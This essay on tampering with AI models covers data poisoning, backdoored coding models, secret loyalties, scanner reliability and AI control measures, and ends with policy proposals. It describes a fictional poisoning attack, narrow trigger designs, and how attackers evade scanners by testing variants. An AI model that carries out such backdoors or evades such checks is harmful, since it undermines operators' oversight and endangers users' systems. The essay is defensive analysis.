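Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. The 2025 guidance had already recommended these signature standards for training data, so an organisation that followed it has less to replace.

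## What to do when tampering cannot be ruled out

An operator who suspects tampering often has to act before anyone can confirm it. Banerjee and Aarne's report for the think tank IAPS opens with a fictional scenario by Banerjee, set in 2028, in which confirmation comes too late to help much.

In the story, AI writes about 95 per cent of the new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their passwords, then study how the company filters its training data. They fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter. The company's next coding model adds exploitable bugs whenever it detects an American project, for example by a federal contractor's naming style. The bugs are subtle, such as rare gaps in login checks, and few enough to pass for the usual errors of AI-written software.

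Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the model for nine months before its developer discovers the backdoor. By then the attackers have administrator access to financial and military systems, and every program updated in those months is suspect. Government and industry end up "effectively rewriting years of infrastructure from scratch". This seems exaggerated, because the model was in use for only nine months and programmers normally keep a record of every change to their code.

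### A backdoor almost too broad to hide

Banerjee raises a more basic doubt about the story in his own essay: "I'm not convinced that it would go unnoticed." He argues that a backdoor that affects all American code would probably also appear in the developer's tests before release. A tester could give the model the same tasks with and without American naming conventions and count the bugs. The test would need many repetitions, though, because the bugs are so infrequent that testers, like customers, could easily miss them.

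In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne suggest narrower triggers for the backdoor. The attackers could use a secret phrase and have agents inside Western companies slip it into chosen files. Or they could require two signs at once, such as American code and a particular company's name. A narrow backdoor is easier to hide but affects fewer programs. Recovery would be easier, because anyone who learned the phrase could search for the files that contain it.

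### How suspicion spreads

Customers who learn of the backdoor still don't know which of their programs contain a planted bug. Suppose an untampered model would have left 100 serious flaws in one company's code over the nine months, and the backdoor added 10. Such a count typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) by chance, so a company that found 110 flaws would have no reason to suspect an attack.

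A hundred such companies together would find about 11,000 flaws instead of 10,000. Chance would typically change a total that size by only about 100, so anyone who knew how many flaws to expect would clearly see the excess. But only one flaw in eleven would be the attackers' work, and nobody could tell which ones were.

Programmers can fix a security hole in code without knowing whether tampering caused it, because it needs fixing either way. Other work is harder to put right. If an agency used a tampered model to summarise intelligence, it can correct the summaries but not the decisions officials based on them.

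Later models may also be suspect, since developers train them partly on text from existing ones. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each piece of this text, so that they could list the successors that learned from a tampered model. Code that customers generated with the tampered model and then published would presumably carry no such label, and other companies' crawlers may have collected it. Banerjee also imagines that if many agents use the same tampered model, one that has received the backdoor's trigger could pass it to the others in ordinary messages. He presents this as an idea he has not examined closely.

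Backups are also suspect. The attackers in the story poisoned the training data, so any checkpoint saved after the model learned from it may contain part of the backdoor. The previous version of the model is a better candidate for a known-good copy, unless the attackers started earlier. Customers have the same problem with backups of their own programs. A backup from before the model's release has none of the bugs the model introduced, but it also lacks nine months of genuine security repairs. Restoring it would not remove intruders who had already used the bugs to get in.

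### What an alarm or a pass means

An operator who is unsure about a model can scan it for tampering. Suppose attackers have tampered with one model in 1,000, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of the tampered models but also flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 models.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
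| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has been tampered with is 90/1,089, or about 8 per cent. For a model that passes, it is 10/98,911, or about 0.01 per cent.

Whether an 8 per cent chance of tampering justifies replacing the model depends on the stakes. On average, replacement is worthwhile if leaving a tampered model in use would cost more than about twelve times as much as replacing it. A hospital or a bank might easily reach that threshold, but someone who uses the model to draft party invitations would not.

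The operator could also run a second scanner. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, a second alarm raises the probability that the model was tampered with from 8 to 89 per cent. But the mistakes may well be related. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model acquires by learning false shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a weakness as if it were a planted backdoor, and two scanners might both flag it in a model that nobody has tampered with.

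Real scanners may also raise more false alarms than this. Microsoft's detector for edited neurons flagged nearly 10 per cent of clean models, and at that rate a flagged model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of having been tampered with.

### An attacker with the same scanner

The figure of 0.01 per cent applies only if attackers don't scan their models before releasing them. An attacker who has the scanner can scan slightly different versions of a tampered model until one passes, then release that one. If one version in ten passes, this takes ten attempts on average.

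If every attacker does this, all 100 tampered models pass. The chance that a passing model is tampered is then

100/(100 + 98,901) ≈ 0.10 per cent

or about one in 990, which is slightly worse than the one in 1,000 before the scan. All 999 alarms are false. If only half the attackers adapt, the figure is about 0.06 per cent, still more than five times what the operator believes.

Backdoors can defeat a scanner even if nobody designed them to. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones in a competition, and tried them on a dozen models that the organisers had left out because their backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made hardly any difference.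 An attacker who can accept a backdoor that works only sometimes may therefore avoid detection without giving up much. The bugs in the 2028 story are of this kind.

Keeping the scanner secret would make it harder for attackers to practice evading it, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend secrecy for the filters that clean training data. But outsiders cannot check how well a secret scanner works. An operator can instead keep a copy of the model and scan it again a year later with a new method. The attacker can no longer change that copy to evade the new scan.

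### The operator's options

An operator who still has doubts after testing can choose among several responses.

| Response | What it costs | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with checks | Reviewers' time and slower work | Reviewers who can recognise a bad output and do not rely on the same model |
| Restrict the model's use | The work it no longer does | Knowledge of where a bad output would do the most harm |
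| Return to a known-good copy | Newer abilities and repairs | A copy from before the tampering, and a rough date for the tampering |
| Retrain | A new training run, with the old model or none in the meantime | A developer who has found the poison and removed it |
| Rebuild what the model produced | Probably the most labour | Records of what the model wrote, and clean tools to replace it with |

Replacing the model prevents new damage but leaves its earlier work in use, so an operator will probably need more than one of these responses. Restricting the model is the quickest response and the easiest to reverse, so it is a sensible first step while somebody investigates.

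Banerjee and Aarne discuss the first two responses as AI control, which means using a model while assuming it may be working for someone else. The operator logs the model's actions for people to review, gives it only narrow tasks, runs it in an isolated environment, and reads its written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Isolation would not have helped much in the 2028 story, because the harm was in the code, which leaves the isolated environment as soon as somebody installs it.

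A second model from another developer could check the first one's work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy from several companies and to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models. But different developers may have trained on the same poisoned repositories, so Banerjee and Aarne go too far when they write that buying from several ensures that a trustworthy model remains if one developer's is compromised. In the story, the attackers designed their examples to pass one company's filter. Another company's filter might have stopped them, but nobody could count on it.

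Many customers use a model over the internet and cannot choose which copy they get or examine its weights. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank FAI, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. A customer who can only send the model questions therefore has to rely on the model's developer, who may have a commercial interest in playing down the problem.

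Retraining helps only if the developer knows which data to leave out, because a new model trained on the same data would probably learn the same backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne say that restarting a training run would be "financially catastrophic" for a developer. Removing the backdoor from the existing weights would be much cheaper, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Their programme's methods could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that no backdoor remained.

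A company could start its review of the outputs with the code that handles logins, payments and outside connections, and leave internal tools until later. Automated review may make this cheaper than the 2028 story assumes. Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that the White House already has a clearinghouse for finding and patching security flaws with AI. But the reviewing model would also have to be free of tampering, or it might approve the bugs it was supposed to find.

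### When doubt does the damage

Admiral Rogers worried in 2015 that people would come to question "the validity of what we all are looking at", as Defense Daily reported. An attacker can benefit from that doubt without altering much. If somebody changes 5 of an agency's 1,000 reports and the agency can't tell which, it has to check or discard all 1,000.

Sean Kanuck, then the US national intelligence officer for cyber issues, told a conference that victims notice at once when an attacker blocks access to their data, according to AFCEA's *Data Integrity Is the Biggest Threat in Cyberspace*. But he said they may not discover that data has been altered until, for example, their financial records fail to balance. He called it "a really bad day" for a president or chief executive who doesn't know whether the data is true.

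A false claim of tampering could have much the same effect, and it requires no access. Someone could claim to have poisoned a popular model's training data two years ago. The developer can refute a specific claim, such as that an intruder swapped the model last Tuesday, by showing that the model's hash on its servers never changed. A vague claim about the training data is much harder to refute, since no scan can prove that a backdoor is absent. Customers might then give up a sound model for a worse one, or spend months checking work that was never altered.

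An operator can reasonably ask anyone who claims to have tampered with a model for a demonstration that others can repeat. A genuine attacker could reveal one trigger, though the operator would then know that trigger. An impostor could plant a backdoor in a copy of an open model and present the copy as the original, but comparing hashes would expose this. It is harder to tell whether a surprising response comes from a planted trigger or an ordinary jailbreak, as the dispute over Pliny and DeepSeek's R1 shows.

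Banerjee and Aarne list the main threats as states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems that have developed their own goals. They leave out criminals because, they argue, tampering with a model takes great skill and pays less than ransomware. That may be true of real tampering, but a blackmailer who only claims to have tampered with a model doesn't need that skill.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, for instance less intelligent or more wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and they describe three forms of it:

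- a political bias in everything the model writes;
- a backdoor;
- a secret loyalty that needs no trigger.

They worry most about secret loyalties and least about the bias, because an evaluator can find the bias by asking enough political questions. They concede that removing it is harder than finding it, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

They also consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, because it lowers the model's test scores. Banerjee adds in a footnote to his essay that an attack can make a model less useful in practice without lowering its scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may not find the cause.

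Distinguishing sabotage from subversion helps in planning a recovery. After sabotage, the victim has some poor work to redo, but the attacker may gain nothing more from it. If a coding model was subverted, the attacker may know which kinds of flaw to look for in every program the model wrote, so those programs remain dangerous after the model is removed.

### Four lines of defence and four proposals

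Banerjee and Aarne propose four defences. Infrastructure security keeps intruders and disloyal employees away from the weights, the training data and the filters. Data auditing checks for poisoned data before training, and model auditing checks the trained model. AI control limits the damage if the other three fail. Banerjee and Aarne describe all four as underdeveloped and control as the least developed.

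One proposal to the US government is to test AI companies with simulated attacks. A precedent is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. It revealed inadequate defences and eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. In the new exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, while private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for large federal contractors.

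The exercises might not cover the attack in the opening story, the poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne say in a footnote that they are unsure how to simulate it, because the poison has to survive a model's entire training.

They also want the standards institute NIST to write voluntary security standards for leading developers, with three levels of protection. The lowest level should withstand an attack by about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest should withstand a state operation with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. NIST published a preliminary draft of related guidance in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), but the draft addresses organisations that adopt AI tools in general.

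The third proposal is a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI developers, data-centre companies and security agencies would warn one another of attacks. Companies would need legal protection, because existing exemptions from antitrust law may not cover rivals who exchange details of poisoned data. The centre could also combine reports of flaws from many customers and detect an excess too small for any one customer to notice.

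Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the government announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security vulnerabilities. This is a different task from warning developers about poisoned training data. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that public discussion of the group has left out CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and that experts think the group could stumble without it. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a proposal that would instead put CISA in charge of protecting AI models and data centres.

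Finally, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA hire three programme managers, one each for detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models. These hires would cost little compared with the other proposals and would address the problems that Reese and colleagues left unsolved.

### Few known cases

A sceptic could object that these proposals are a large response to a small number of incidents. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening, but the evidence for their example, Pliny's supposed backdoor in R1, is thin. Ordinary errors are far more common than tampering. Even in the 2028 story, the planted bugs go unnoticed because AI-written code has so many accidental ones.

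Banerjee knows of few cases in which one state sabotaged another's technology. His essay names Stuxnet and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. But he suspects that the known cases are a skewed sample, an example of survivorship bias, because victims prefer not to publicise an attack, attackers have no reason to, and the most successful operations may never come to light. The malware fast16 supports his suspicion, since its first public analysis came two decades after its creation.

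The argument is sound, but it does not show that hidden attacks exist, because there would also be no reports if nobody had attacked. Suppose the public learns of one successful backdoor in 20, and has so far heard of no confirmed case in a leading model. If there were 10 such backdoors, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 60, it would be under 5 per cent. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against a few hidden attacks and fairly strong evidence against a large number, unless fewer than one in 20 come to light.

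Counting incidents also understates the danger of planted flaws. Accidental flaws are scattered, and an attacker has to search for each one. Someone who planted flaws in thousands of programs knows what to look for and can use them all on the same day.

The objection is stronger against some defences than others. Code review, reliable backups and records of training data help with accidents as well as attacks, so they are worth having even if tampering is very rare. Reese and colleagues found that some of their methods for detecting backdoors can also find and fix accidental faults. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams to protect against insiders, but this helps only if there is an attacker. They acknowledge that it slows work and may make the filters worse, which would let more accidental faults into the model.
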